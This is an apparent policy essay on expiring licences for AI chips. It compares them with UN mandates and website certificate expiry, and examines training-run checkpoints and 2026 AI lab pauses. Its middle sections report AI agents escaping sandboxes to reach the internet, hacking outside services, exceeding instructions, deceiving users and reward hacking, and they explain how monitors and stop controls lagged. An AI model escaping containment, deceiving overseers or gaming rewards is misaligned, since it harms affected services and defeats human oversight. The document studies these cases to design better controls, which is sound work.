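The gap in the Syrian mandate in July 2020 lasted seventeen and a half hours. A training run whose licences could not outlast its mandate would have stopped at midnight and stayed off until the new mandate took effect. The Council reached an agreement six days after the first draft in the final week. The seven days of slack in the 28-day mandate described earlier would just have covered those six days, provided the first draft was ready on day 21. No amount of slack would have saved the mandate in 2023, because Russia was willing to let it end.

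When a UN mandate ends, the work it authorized may also continue on another basis. Syria could permit aid convoys itself, which probably made it easier for its ally Russia to accept the end of the Council's authorization. An AI developer would have nowhere else to get a valid licence. If the chips resisted tampering, four governments that withheld their signatures would therefore have more power than a Council member that vetoed a mandate, and they could ask for more in return for signing. Governments that gained from a delay, perhaps because they had their own AI projects, would be the most likely to withhold their signatures.

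Enforcing a mandate through chips would also change what the states argued about. Russia can deny that UN sanctions on Iran have returned, and its officials can act accordingly. Nobody could keep a training run going just by claiming that its mandate was still valid, because the chips would require a signature. But the chips could not check whether six governments had the right to sign, or whether one of them had first ignored a dispute procedure. If the states disagreed about that, whoever held enough keys could keep the run going, and the governments that thought the signatures unlawful would have to take their case to the other members in the meantime.

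## Website certificates: outages caused by missed renewals

Web browsers have long enforced expiry dates strictly, and their records show how often people miss renewals that nobody wanted to refuse. When a browser connects to a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a file that links the site's name to its public key for a stated period. A certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust, checks that the applicant controls the name and signs the file. The browser checks the signature, the name and the dates. If the certificate has expired, the browser blocks the page and shows a warning.

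A certificate therefore works as a lease. The visitor's browser checks it, so the site's operator can't tamper with the check. Operators renew certificates in very large numbers. CertObserver's *When are TLS certificates renewed, and how often after expiration?*, a study of the public logs of new certificates, counted more than 316 million certificates that expired in May 2026.

### Why cancelling a certificate often fails

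An authority may need to cancel a certificate before it expires, for instance because a thief has stolen the site's secret key or an impostor has tricked the authority into issuing the certificate. Browsers then have to find out about the cancellation. They can download a signed list of cancelled certificates, or they can use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask the authority about a single certificate and wait for the answer.

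*Towards Short-Lived Certificates* (Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues, 2012) reported that most browsers carried on without alerting the user when they checked whether a certificate had been revoked and got no answer. An attacker who controlled part of the visitor's connection could therefore keep using a stolen certificate after it was revoked by blocking the check.

Browser makers had reasons not to require an answer from the certificate authority before loading a page. A traveller at an airport may have to pay on the network's own secure page before reaching the rest of the internet, and until then the browser can't contact the authority. If browsers required an answer, the traveller could not pay, and a breakdown at one authority would cut off every site that used its certificates.

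Even when a browser got an answer about whether a certificate had been cancelled, the answer could be out of date. DigiNotar, a certificate authority that attackers broke into in 2011, was still vouching for certificates well after the attack. Browsers also typically kept each answer for a few days. Markham (2014) pointed out in *Short-lived certs*, a message to a Mozilla mailing list, that an attacker could save a favourable answer and keep presenting it until it expired. If answers stay valid for three days, a one-year certificate that the authority can cancel is about as risky as a three-day certificate that it can't cancel.

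Authorities have started to abandon the online service, though lists of cancelled certificates remain in use. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, switched its service off on 6 August 2025. At its peak, the service had handled about 340 billion queries a month. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, because the authority could see from each query which site a particular visitor was opening. Google Trust Services, Google's certificate authority, also planned to stop in 2025 but postponed the date to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time (*OCSP Support Update*, 2025).

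### A new certificate every day

Topalovic and colleagues proposed replacing cancellation with expiry. A website's owner would still buy a certificate for a year, but would receive a web address for downloading certificates that each lasted four days. A program on the site's server would fetch a new one every day. To cancel the site's certificate, the authority would stop supplying new ones.

By the earlier formulas, a four-day lease with daily renewal has three days of slack and an overrun of three to four days. That overrun is no worse than with a cancellation that takes effect only when the browser's saved copy of the certificate's status expires. Expiry also works on old browsers, because they already check certificate dates. If a download fails, the site keeps working on the previous day's certificate while engineers look for the fault.

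The authority could sign each certificate on request, or sign them in batches and keep its secret key disconnected from the internet. Signing in batches protects the key better, but a thief who breaks into the server gets a supply of certificates for future dates, which are usable only with the website's own secret key. In either case, an attacker who can keep the authority offline for several days can bring down all the sites that depend on it.

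A site that switches to four-day certificates may still have a valid one-year certificate. If someone has stolen that certificate's key, the new ones don't help. Topalovic and colleagues suggested that browsers remember which sites use short certificates and refuse longer ones from them. The hypothetical nine-state project would have the same problem if it cut its leases from a month to 13 hours, because an operator could keep using any unexpired monthly licence. The chips would need an instruction to reject monthly licences.

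### Forty-seven days by 2029

The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers vote as separate groups, sets the rules for public certificates. In April 2025 they agreed to reduce the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 authorities in favour, none against and five abstaining. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla voted in favour. The ballot argues that browsers enforce expiry dates far more reliably than cancellations. Authorities must already cancel certain certificates within 24 hours, but do not consistently do so.

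The table combines the dates in GlobalSign's *Upcoming Changes to TLS Validity FAQs* with those in Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*.

| From | Longest life allowed | Let's Encrypt's default |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 90 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
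| 16 February 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

The ballot also limits how long an authority can reuse a check that the applicant controls the site's domain name. The limit was 398 days and will be ten days from March 2029. A site that renews a 47-day certificate once a month will then need new proof of control for each renewal.

Since January 2026, Let's Encrypt has offered much shorter-lived certificates, which last 160 hours, a little under seven days. McPherrin (2026) explains in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that they are optional, with no plan to make them the default, because not every site has automated its renewals.

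Few sites have chosen very short certificates. Helme's *Top 1 Million Analysis* (2026) examined about 658,000 certificates on popular websites in June. Only 0.3 percent were valid for 47 days or less, while 77.4 percent were valid for 48 to 90 days. Another 14.7 percent were valid for 201 to 398 days. Authorities can no longer issue certificates that last that long, but those issued before the March deadline remain valid. Let's Encrypt reported in July, in *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, that the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days.

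TWCA of Taiwan, one of the certificate authorities that abstained, thought the final cut to 47 days was too drastic. In its voting statement, quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, it warned that sites unable to automate might give up secure connections altogether. Browsers warn visitors more forcefully about an expired certificate than about the lack of a secure connection, so such a site could look safer after giving up secure connections. Buyers of AI chips could similarly be tempted to choose unlicensed chips if licensed ones often stopped by accident and unlicensed ones were still on sale.

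### Mobile networks that failed together

Certificates also control access inside equipment that the public never sees. On 6 December 2018, mobile data failed in several countries because of equipment that directs data traffic at the centre of mobile networks. The Swedish company Ericsson made the equipment, and its *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) identified an expired certificate in two versions of the software as the main cause.

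The Japanese operator SoftBank had these machines in Tokyo and Osaka, and reported that all of them malfunctioned at 1:39 PM (SoftBank, 2018). The same software failed at the same time for operators in 11 countries. According to a copy of SoftBank's notice published by TelecomTV, customers across Japan lost 4G service for nearly four and a half hours, until 6:04 PM. Many of their phones switched to the older 3G network and overloaded it.

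O2 customers in the United Kingdom lost mobile data. Engadget (2018) put O2's total customer base at 32 million and SoftBank's at 40 million, but not all of them necessarily lost service. SoftBank said it was still investigating how many of its customers were affected. The repair took longer in Britain, where Ericsson had been working on the fault since early morning and hoped to restore full service by the next morning.

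The certificate was part of the software, so its expiry disabled the whole program. SoftBank recovered by installing an older version on every machine. It had been running the faulty version for nine months, and normal service would not have revealed the problem. Engineers could have found it by setting a test machine's clock forward.

A second centre usually protects a network against fire or power failure, but it did not help here because it ran the same software with the same expiry date. Spare signing machines would not help the nine states either if every machine held a certificate that expired in the same minute. Each government could give its machines' certificates different expiry dates and avoid the dates used by the other governments.

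Staggering expiry dates is harder for chips. In a training run that needs every chip, the first licence to expire could halt the whole run, so staggering the dates might halt it sooner. The project could instead give the earliest dates to a few spare chips. If those chips stopped, engineers would learn that renewals were failing while the working chips still had several hours left on their licences.

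### A replacement certificate that arrived too late

Five months after the Ericsson failure, Mozilla made a similar mistake with Firefox. To protect users from malicious software, Firefox accepts only add-ons that Mozilla has signed. Nearly all of these signatures depended on a single intermediate certificate, which vouches for other certificates. According to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), this certificate expired just after 1 AM Greenwich time on 4 May 2019.

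Saint-Andre and Miller (2019) say in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* that Mozilla had generated a replacement for an expiring intermediate certificate and planned to deploy it, but did not foresee that almost all add-ons would stop working for millions of users when the old one expired. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) traces the misunderstanding to an earlier incident, when engineers switched off the date check for the certificates at the end of the chain. This left people confused about whether Firefox still checked the date on the intermediate certificate. Mozilla's tests did not cover what the browser would do on a future date.

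Mozilla noticed the failure at about 6 PM Pacific time on 3 May, almost as soon as the certificate expired. The first repair went out nearly nine hours later, at 2:44 AM, according to BTW Media. Each copy of Firefox checked its add-ons about once a day, at its own time. If those checks were spread evenly, slightly more than a third of users would have been affected before the repair went out. The delay between checks gave users an accidental grace period of up to 24 hours. A daily check in an AI chip would likewise let the chip run up to a day longer after its authorization expired.

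The fix was itself an add-on, so it could not rely on the expired certificate. Mozilla sent it through a separate system called Studies, which some users had switched off and had to turn on to receive the fix. Mozilla later deleted the usage data it had collected from people who enabled data collection for this purpose. A permanent fix required new versions of Firefox, which were available by 9 May. Mozilla told people with much older versions to install an extension by hand. The process was slow largely because a new certificate had to reach each user's browser before it had any effect.

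An AI chip that has stopped would need to keep enough of itself running to receive a new licence or corrected firmware. It would also need a way to verify the firmware if the usual signing certificate had expired. The manufacturer could build in a second public key for repairs and keep the matching secret key offline. But whoever held that key could also install firmware that ignored leases, so a repair should need as many signatures as any other firmware update. The nine governments should practise producing a repair before they need it.

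### When automatic renewal breaks

Automated renewal doesn't depend on people remembering dates, but it can fail without anyone noticing. An incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla, a public tracker where certificate authorities report their mistakes, describes one such failure from 2026. A program that renewed certificates for a group of test websites always installed the latest version of another tool it needed. Renewal stopped working when that tool's developers changed its commands.

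The certificate expired on about 8 June, and nobody noticed until someone investigated on 1 July, 23 days later. The operator had improved its monitoring after an earlier incident, but a mistake in the settings of an outside monitoring tool left a new gap. A fallback that kept part of the system running also helped hide the fault. The consequences were small because these were test sites, but a payment system or an AI service could have failed in the same way.

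To catch such failures, an alarm should run separately from the renewal program and check the certificate the server is actually using. A record that the certificate authority issued a new one isn't enough, because the server may never have installed it. For AI chips, it would be more useful to measure the allowance left on each chip than the number of licences sent. The alarm should sound as soon as a renewal is late, while most of the time between the scheduled renewal and expiry remains.

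Let's Encrypt recommends renewing a certificate about two thirds of the way through its life. That leaves 30 days before expiry on a 90-day certificate, 15 days on a 45-day one and about 53 hours on a 160-hour one. Cloudflare's *Validity periods and renewal* lists renewal times that leave a slightly smaller share of the lifetime on its shorter certificates, with seven days left on a one-month certificate and three days on a two-week one.

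Let's Encrypt also warns against fixed renewal intervals. A program that renews every 60 days has 30 days to spare with today's 90-day certificates. With 64-day certificates it will have four days, and with 45-day certificates the site will have no valid certificate for the last 15 days of each interval. An authority that shortens a lease can therefore cause an outage at a site where nothing else has changed. To prevent this, Let's Encrypt offers a feature that lets the authority tell each server when to renew. The nine states should probably do the same for their data centres instead of letting operators write the interval into their own software.

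Renewals can also fail because the issuing authority stops working. On 8 May 2026, Let's Encrypt found a problem with one of its root certificates, the certificates at the top of the chain of trust, and stopped issuing certificates. VPNCentral's *Let's Encrypt Restores Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Incident* says the halt lasted from 18:37 to 21:03 Greenwich time, nearly two and a half hours. Existing certificates kept working. The halt would have used up less than 5 percent of the slack (the time between scheduled renewal and expiry) on a 160-hour certificate renewed at two thirds of its life, and about 20 percent of the slack on a 13-hour AI lease renewed every hour. Every two-hour lease renewed hourly would have expired before the authority recovered.

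### Does frequent renewal make mistakes rarer?

Supporters of short-lived certificates often argue that frequent renewal is safer because people get more practice. At a company that renews once a year, the instructions may have been lost or the employee who wrote them may have left. When Let's Encrypt started in 2015, it chose a 90-day lifetime partly to push sites to automate renewal, while leaving enough time for those that still renewed by hand. The CA/Browser Forum also expects its shorter limits to encourage better automation, though it treats this as a side benefit.

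The blog Unmitigated Risk (2017) quoted the head of a certificate company, who objected that frequent renewal was a different task from occasional renewal and that it frightened companies' IT staff. The blog's author replied that he had worked on a Microsoft system with certificates that lasted about 12 hours. Both were speaking from experience with their own products, and neither gave failure rates. Surveys by companies that sell renewal software are also weak evidence, because those companies gain when customers fear outages.

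CertObserver's figures are better, since they come from public logs and cover hundreds of millions of certificates. It counted a renewal as late if a matching certificate first appeared in the logs within five days after the old one expired. The last two columns of the table convert its rates into yearly figures, assuming that sites renew 90-day certificates a month before they expire, which was the most common time.

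| Life of certificate | Late renewals per 100 certificates | Renewals a year | Late renewals a year per 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 to 398 days | 6.0 | About 1 | About 6 |
| 101 to 200 days | 6.0 | About 2 or more | About 11 or more |
| 90 to 100 days | 0.4 | About 6 | About 2.4 |

A site with 90-day certificates has about 40% as many late renewals a year as a site with one-year certificates. Each renewal is only one-fifteenth as likely to be late, but there are about six times as many of them.

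The middle row is evidence against the argument from practice. Sites with certificates of 101 to 200 days renew about twice as often as those with one-year certificates, or more, yet they are late just as often per certificate, so they have more late renewals a year. If practice alone made people reliable, these sites should be late less often per certificate. It is more likely that 90-day certificates succeed because machines renew most of them. Operators who trust their automation are also more likely to choose short certificates, so short certificates might work less well for operators who had no choice.

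These figures count certificates, some of which may not have caused an outage because the site had closed or had installed a different certificate in time. CertObserver found no matching renewal for 27.7 percent of the certificates, many of which may have had replacements covering a slightly different list of names. It also excluded renewals more than five days late, so a 23-day lapse like the one at the test sites would not have counted as late. The comparison between lifetimes is probably more reliable than any of the individual rates.

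For certificates of up to seven days, CertObserver found that 3.7 percent of renewals were late, but almost all of those came from one-day certificates for a single security product. We can learn little from them about Let's Encrypt's 160-hour certificates. A site that renews a 160-hour certificate at two thirds of its life renews about 82 times a year. To have no more late renewals a year than a site with 90-day certificates, it could be late only about once in 3,400 renewals. An automatic system with two days to retry might achieve that, but nobody has published a measurement.

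Practice also improves only the parts of a system that it exercises. Firefox had checked its add-ons every day, but Mozilla had never tested what would happen when the intermediate certificate expired. Similarly, routine renewals had not prepared Amazon's engineers for the mass renewal of server leases in 2025.

In the nine-state project, the data centre would request a licence every hour, so a fault in the requests would show up quickly, and the 12 hours of slack would leave time to retry. The governments would vote on a mandate about 17 times a year. Their signing machines might also contain certificates that need renewal only once every few years, after the people who installed them have left. These certificates are the most likely to cause an accidental halt, so the project should make a list of their expiry dates one of its first documents.

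## Stopping and resuming a large training run

An accidental halt does less harm to a training run than to a mobile network, because no outside users are waiting on the run and the operator can resume from saved work. Operators already need to be able to resume, since the machines in a large run break down several times a day. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also deliberately paused some of their training. These breakdowns and pauses give a fair idea of how much harm a lapsed lease would do and how long a lease should be.

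### What a checkpoint saves

A checkpoint contains the current weights and whatever else the training program needs to resume from the same point. This includes its place in the training data and usually two running averages for each weight, which the program uses to calculate the next adjustment to that weight. The chips write a checkpoint to storage at regular intervals. After a stop, the operator loads the latest checkpoint and repeats any work done after it was saved.

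Suppose a run on 10,000 chips saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and takes 20 minutes to restart. A stop at a random moment loses 15 minutes of work on average, so the total loss with the restart is 35 minutes, or about 5,800 chip-hours. If permission to continue takes another day, the run loses 240,000 more chip-hours. Unless the halt is very short, most of the lost chip time is idle time.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or one every 2 hours 47 minutes. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance and updates, and most of the others came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every 27 minutes.

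More frequent failures call for more frequent saves. Let d be the time the chips pause for each save, c the time between saves, and M the average time between interruptions. Saving takes up d/c of the run, and repeating lost work takes up about c/2M. The total is smallest when:

c = √(2dM)

If each save pauses the chips for 15 seconds, a run interrupted as often as Meta's should save about every nine minutes. Saving and repeating lost work would then take up 5.5 percent of its time. The run with 100,000 chips should save about every four minutes and would lose about 14 percent of its time. An operator who saves that often would lose little work when a lease expires.

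### How an expiry differs from a breakdown

When one chip breaks, the rest wait while the operator brings in a spare machine and reloads the checkpoint. Licence expiry can stop every chip at once, including the spares, and the operator cannot restart them without new licences.

The operator may also miss the chance to make a final save. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip with no allowance left stops computing, and it may then be unable to copy its part of the weights to storage. The run would have to resume from its last regular checkpoint, losing a few minutes of work if saves are frequent but several hours if the operator saves only a few times a day.

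An expiry comes with notice, unlike a breakdown. If a 13-hour lease is renewed every hour, the operator learns of a missed renewal 12 hours before the chips stop. With half an hour left on the lease, the training program could save an extra checkpoint, check that it is complete and then shut down. It should keep the previous checkpoint until that check is done, because chips that count their own clock cycles will run out at slightly different times, and a chip that stops during a save could leave an unusable file.

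To resume from an encrypted checkpoint, the operator needs new licences and key shares from enough governments. A run stopped by a cut cable could stay stopped after engineers had repaired the cable, because it was night in several capitals and too few officials were available to approve the restart. The governments could avoid this by agreeing in advance that their machines will unlock the latest checkpoint automatically while the mandate is still in force.

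### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from producing output in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. The company restored a more restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what could resume.

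Halting a model's output also halts reinforcement learning, which needs that output to train on. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause covered some of the training of Astra, a model the company suspected could carry out serious cyberattacks without human help.

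Smaller runs then went ahead under stricter controls, while the largest planned run stayed on hold. Fortune reported that other research and work on customer products continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. It is unclear how much training had taken place before the hold, because OpenAI called the large run "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" it. This matters because delaying a run that has barely begun is easier than interrupting one that is nearly finished.

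OpenAI made these decisions itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if its models' abilities were outpacing its safety work. The company said the new security work had brought great cost and delays to its research. Axios noted that the pause could put OpenAI on a different release schedule from Anthropic while both were preparing to go public. A state that hosts a joint project could face similar pressure from rivals outside the project.

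OpenAI also set a time limit for later emergencies. When its monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A lease also halts activity when doubt remains, but here the halt depends on staff following the rule.

### Two and a half hours to stop one run

The rule was tested on 20 September, when an agent that was meant to have no internet access found a gap in the network controls and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

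The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) says this caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times as long as the August rule allowed. These were close to ideal conditions for a stop order, because the operator controlled the machines, knew about the breach and had no reason to protect the run.

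OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences further. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found several ways to escape and reach the internet, which the company says it has fixed.

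OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced on 23 October that training had resumed. Training had restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, the day of the incident, although OpenAI says it decided on the wider pause only after stopping the first run. The two-and-a-half-hour figure applies only to that first run.

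Two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a trial review earlier in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the repairs. If the nine states made a restart depend on repairs, they would need inspectors who could check that the repairs had been made.

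### Pausing part of a run

Anthropic paused less of its training. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks with the tools and scoring rules for practising them. One run can mix many environments, so a developer can withdraw the risky ones and keep the others.

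Anthropic paused some AI training to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the sealed environments in which its models work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By 31 August, most of the reinforcement learning had resumed. Some environments still needed human review, and others needed a new version of the monitoring software. Earlier that month, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed.

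| Pause in 2026 | What stopped | How long | What the pause left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Other research and work on customer products |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | Reinforcement learning for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | Smaller runs, under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools | 11 days | Less capable models |
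| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | Lower-risk environments |

In every case in the table, the developer decided when to stop and when to resume. The pauses are good evidence that a company can interrupt valuable training for weeks and then resume it, but much weaker evidence that governments could stop a company, or a host state, that wanted to continue.

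The nine states could copy Anthropic's selective approach by listing the permitted environments in each mandate. They could then withdraw permission for one environment without ending the run. The chips alone couldn't enforce the list, because the arithmetic looks much the same whatever task the model is practising. Inspectors or trusted software would have to check which environments the run was using.

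### Continuing only with a safety case

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument about a system's risks, backed by evidence. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI treats meeting their standard as an aspiration because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

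The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. A detailed summary by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by a Chinese financial news site, sets out the procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case. It covers how training discourages bad behaviour, how the sealed environments contain the model, and how monitors watch it.
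2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
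5. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, the company starts a prepared plan to pause all the affected runs.

The September incident is an example of the last step. OpenAI's safety case for that run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption proved false during the run.

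The summary mentions no end date for an approved safety case. If there is none, approval lasts until something happens to end it, which makes it a one-off approval with better arrangements for stopping. The fourth step is the only one in which permission lapses by default, as it would under a lease, and it applies only after an alert. If the monitors miss a problem and no one finds a flaw in the argument, the run never has to go back to the reviewers.

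OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says a model must pass related safety reviews before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before its release to customers. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. But a model can spend months in the research stage, and a review at the end of a stage doesn't limit how long the stage lasts.

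The nine states could add the missing expiration date by requiring an updated safety case for every new mandate. Every few weeks, the developer would have to show that the safety case's assumptions still held for a model that had become more capable since the last one. Experts from a country other than the developer's could write the dissenting report.

Meeting such conditions takes computing power even when nothing stops. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as generating the output it monitors, though the figure varies widely between jobs.

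### Permission that lasts 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service, introduced in November, that can enforce the company's internal approvals and halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job receives an identity number, and any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once someone ends the job, Control Room refuses its requests.

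The 35-second delay occurs because the software stores recent answers instead of checking each request anew. A stored answer is in effect a very short lease. If Control Room fails, the software rejects all requests until Control Room recovers. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this already applied to research on frontier models and was due to cover other research within days.

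If Control Room had existed in September, it could have shortened only the part of the two and a half hours that came after someone decided to stop the run. The Insider reports that the monitor, itself an AI model, can send the stop command, which would remove much of the human delay. But without a stop command or a breakdown, permission continues indefinitely.

OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because its researchers' own programs are numerous and often change, which is similar to the earlier argument for keeping a lease check outside the training program. But OpenAI controls Control Room, so the system restrains the company's researchers rather than the company itself. Because Control Room acts on model output, it can stop reinforcement learning but probably not the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from stored text. A licence check in the chip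 would stop both stages.

### Choosing a lease for a 100-day run

Suppose the nine-state project plans a 100-day run, with licences that the governments' machines renew every hour. Something interrupts the renewals once every 30 days on average, so the project can expect about 3.3 interruptions during the run. Most are short and a few are long. The usual simple model is the exponential distribution, in which the chance that an interruption lasts longer than s hours is e^(−s/m), where m is the average length, here two hours.

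The run halts only if an interruption outlasts the slack. If N is the expected number of interruptions and s is the slack:

accidental halts per run = N × e^(−s/m)

With a slack of four hours, this gives 3.33 × e^(−2), or 0.45. The table compares three leases. As before, the longest overrun is the slack plus the hour between renewals.

| Length of lease | Slack | Accidental halts per run | Longest overrun |
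|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 4 hours | 0.45, or nearly one in every two runs | 5 hours |
| 13 hours | 12 hours | 0.008, or one in about 120 runs | 13 hours |
| 25 hours | 24 hours | 0.00002, or one in about 49,000 runs | 25 hours |

The calculation assumes every interruption begins just when a renewal is due. Most would begin a little earlier, while the chips had more permission left, so the true figures would be slightly lower.

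If an accidental halt delays the project by a day, increasing the slack from four hours to 12 prevents an average of nearly 11 hours of delay per run. Increasing it from 12 hours to 24 prevents only another 12 minutes, but lets the run continue for 12 more hours after the states have withdrawn their consent. On these assumptions, the 13-hour lease is a sensible choice, with a longest overrun of about 0.5 percent of the run's length.

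The project could also calculate the slack from the number of accidental halts it would tolerate. To tolerate h halts per run, it needs m × ln(N/h) of slack. If it accepted one halt in every 20 runs, 8.4 hours would be enough.

Whether 13 hours is fast enough depends on what the states are trying to prevent. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through its newer monitoring system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped. According to Business Today, that was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If four governments had switched off their signing machines within 17 hours of such an alert, a 13-hour lease would have stopped the chips before the breach. With a 25-hour lease, they would have had only five hours to decide. In September the agent had reached the internet before the alert arrived, so none of these leases would have prevented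 that. For such cases, the project would still need automatic blocking and a quick stop order.

### Delays that last for days or weeks

The figures in the table depend heavily on the average length of an interruption. If the average were four hours instead of two, a slack of 12 hours would give 0.17 halts per run, about 20 times as many. A project that had recorded only a few short interruptions could easily make an error of that size.

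The shape of the distribution matters even more. With an average of two hours, the model implies that only about one interruption in 160,000 lasts longer than a day and effectively none lasts six days. But the UN Security Council took six days to get from its first draft to an agreement on Syrian aid in July 2020, and the certificate on Mozilla's bug tracker lapsed unnoticed for 23 days. Records of cable faults can't predict how long a council will take to agree, because the two delays have different causes.

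Suppose the governments vote on the mandate four times during the 100-day run, and one vote in 50 is more than two days late because an official forgot it or the members were still negotiating. If the chips' own slack were the only protection, late votes would cause 0.08 halts per run, about ten times as many as technical faults cause with 12 hours of slack. Doubling the slack to 24 hours would not prevent any of the halts caused by late votes.

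This is why the votes need separate slack, such as the seven days in the 28-day mandate. The project can set the slack in the licences from its record of technical faults, and the slack in the mandate from its record of late decisions. Reminders and an alarm would help more with forgotten votes than a longer lease would. If four governments want the run to end, the halt is deliberate, and the slack should not be long enough to let the run finish anyway.

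A disputed vote can also waste far more computing time than a technical fault. A two-week halt on 10,000 chips wastes about 3.4 million chip-hours if the chips stand idle. The loss would be smaller if the project's licences let the chips do other approved work in the meantime.

### The saved model after a halt

After a halt, the latest checkpoint still holds what the model has learned, and anyone who can unlock it and has suitable chips can resume the run. The partly trained model may also be useful as it is, particularly if the run was close to completion.

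Cancelling a release, or even ending a training run, leaves the developer with a starting point for the next run. In September, OpenAI said it would not resume training the model that had reached the chatbot. It also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had deceived users and exceeded its instructions in tests. But thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report saying that the company hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning.

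To make a halt last, the nine states would have to control the checkpoints as well as the chips. The hardware could encrypt each checkpoint before writing it to storage, so that six of the nine governments would have to help unlock it. The four governments that ended the run could then also prevent it from resuming elsewhere by refusing to help unlock its checkpoints.

The overrun, however, gives a dishonest operator time to copy the readable weights to unlicensed chips elsewhere. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. A connection that carries ten gigabits a second could send them in less than half an hour, and a 13-hour lease can overrun by as much as 13 hours. The project therefore needs to limit what can leave the data centre from the first day of the run, because limits imposed after a vote has failed may come too late.

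The states could also refuse to let the operator keep progress made after they withdrew consent. Anthropic did something similar for technical reasons in February 2026, when it discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview. The model had started to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly, so the company resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model learned to do this. After a halt, the nine states could likewise unlock only the last checkpoint saved before they withdrew consent. They would have to keep that checkpoint where the operator could not alter it, and agree on who would delete the later ones.

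## Deployed models: ending permission for a service others depend on

Halting a training run mainly wastes chip time, but halting a deployed model also cuts off its users, and restarting it later doesn't make up for the hours they went without it. A clinic may use the model to check prescriptions, or a software company may have built a product on it. States that end a lease on a deployment therefore have to consider both how soon and how abruptly the service stops.

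### Many copies at many sites

A deployment consists of many copies of a model, each answering its own requests, whereas the chips in a training run have to wait for one another. If one site loses its licences, other sites can serve some of its users.

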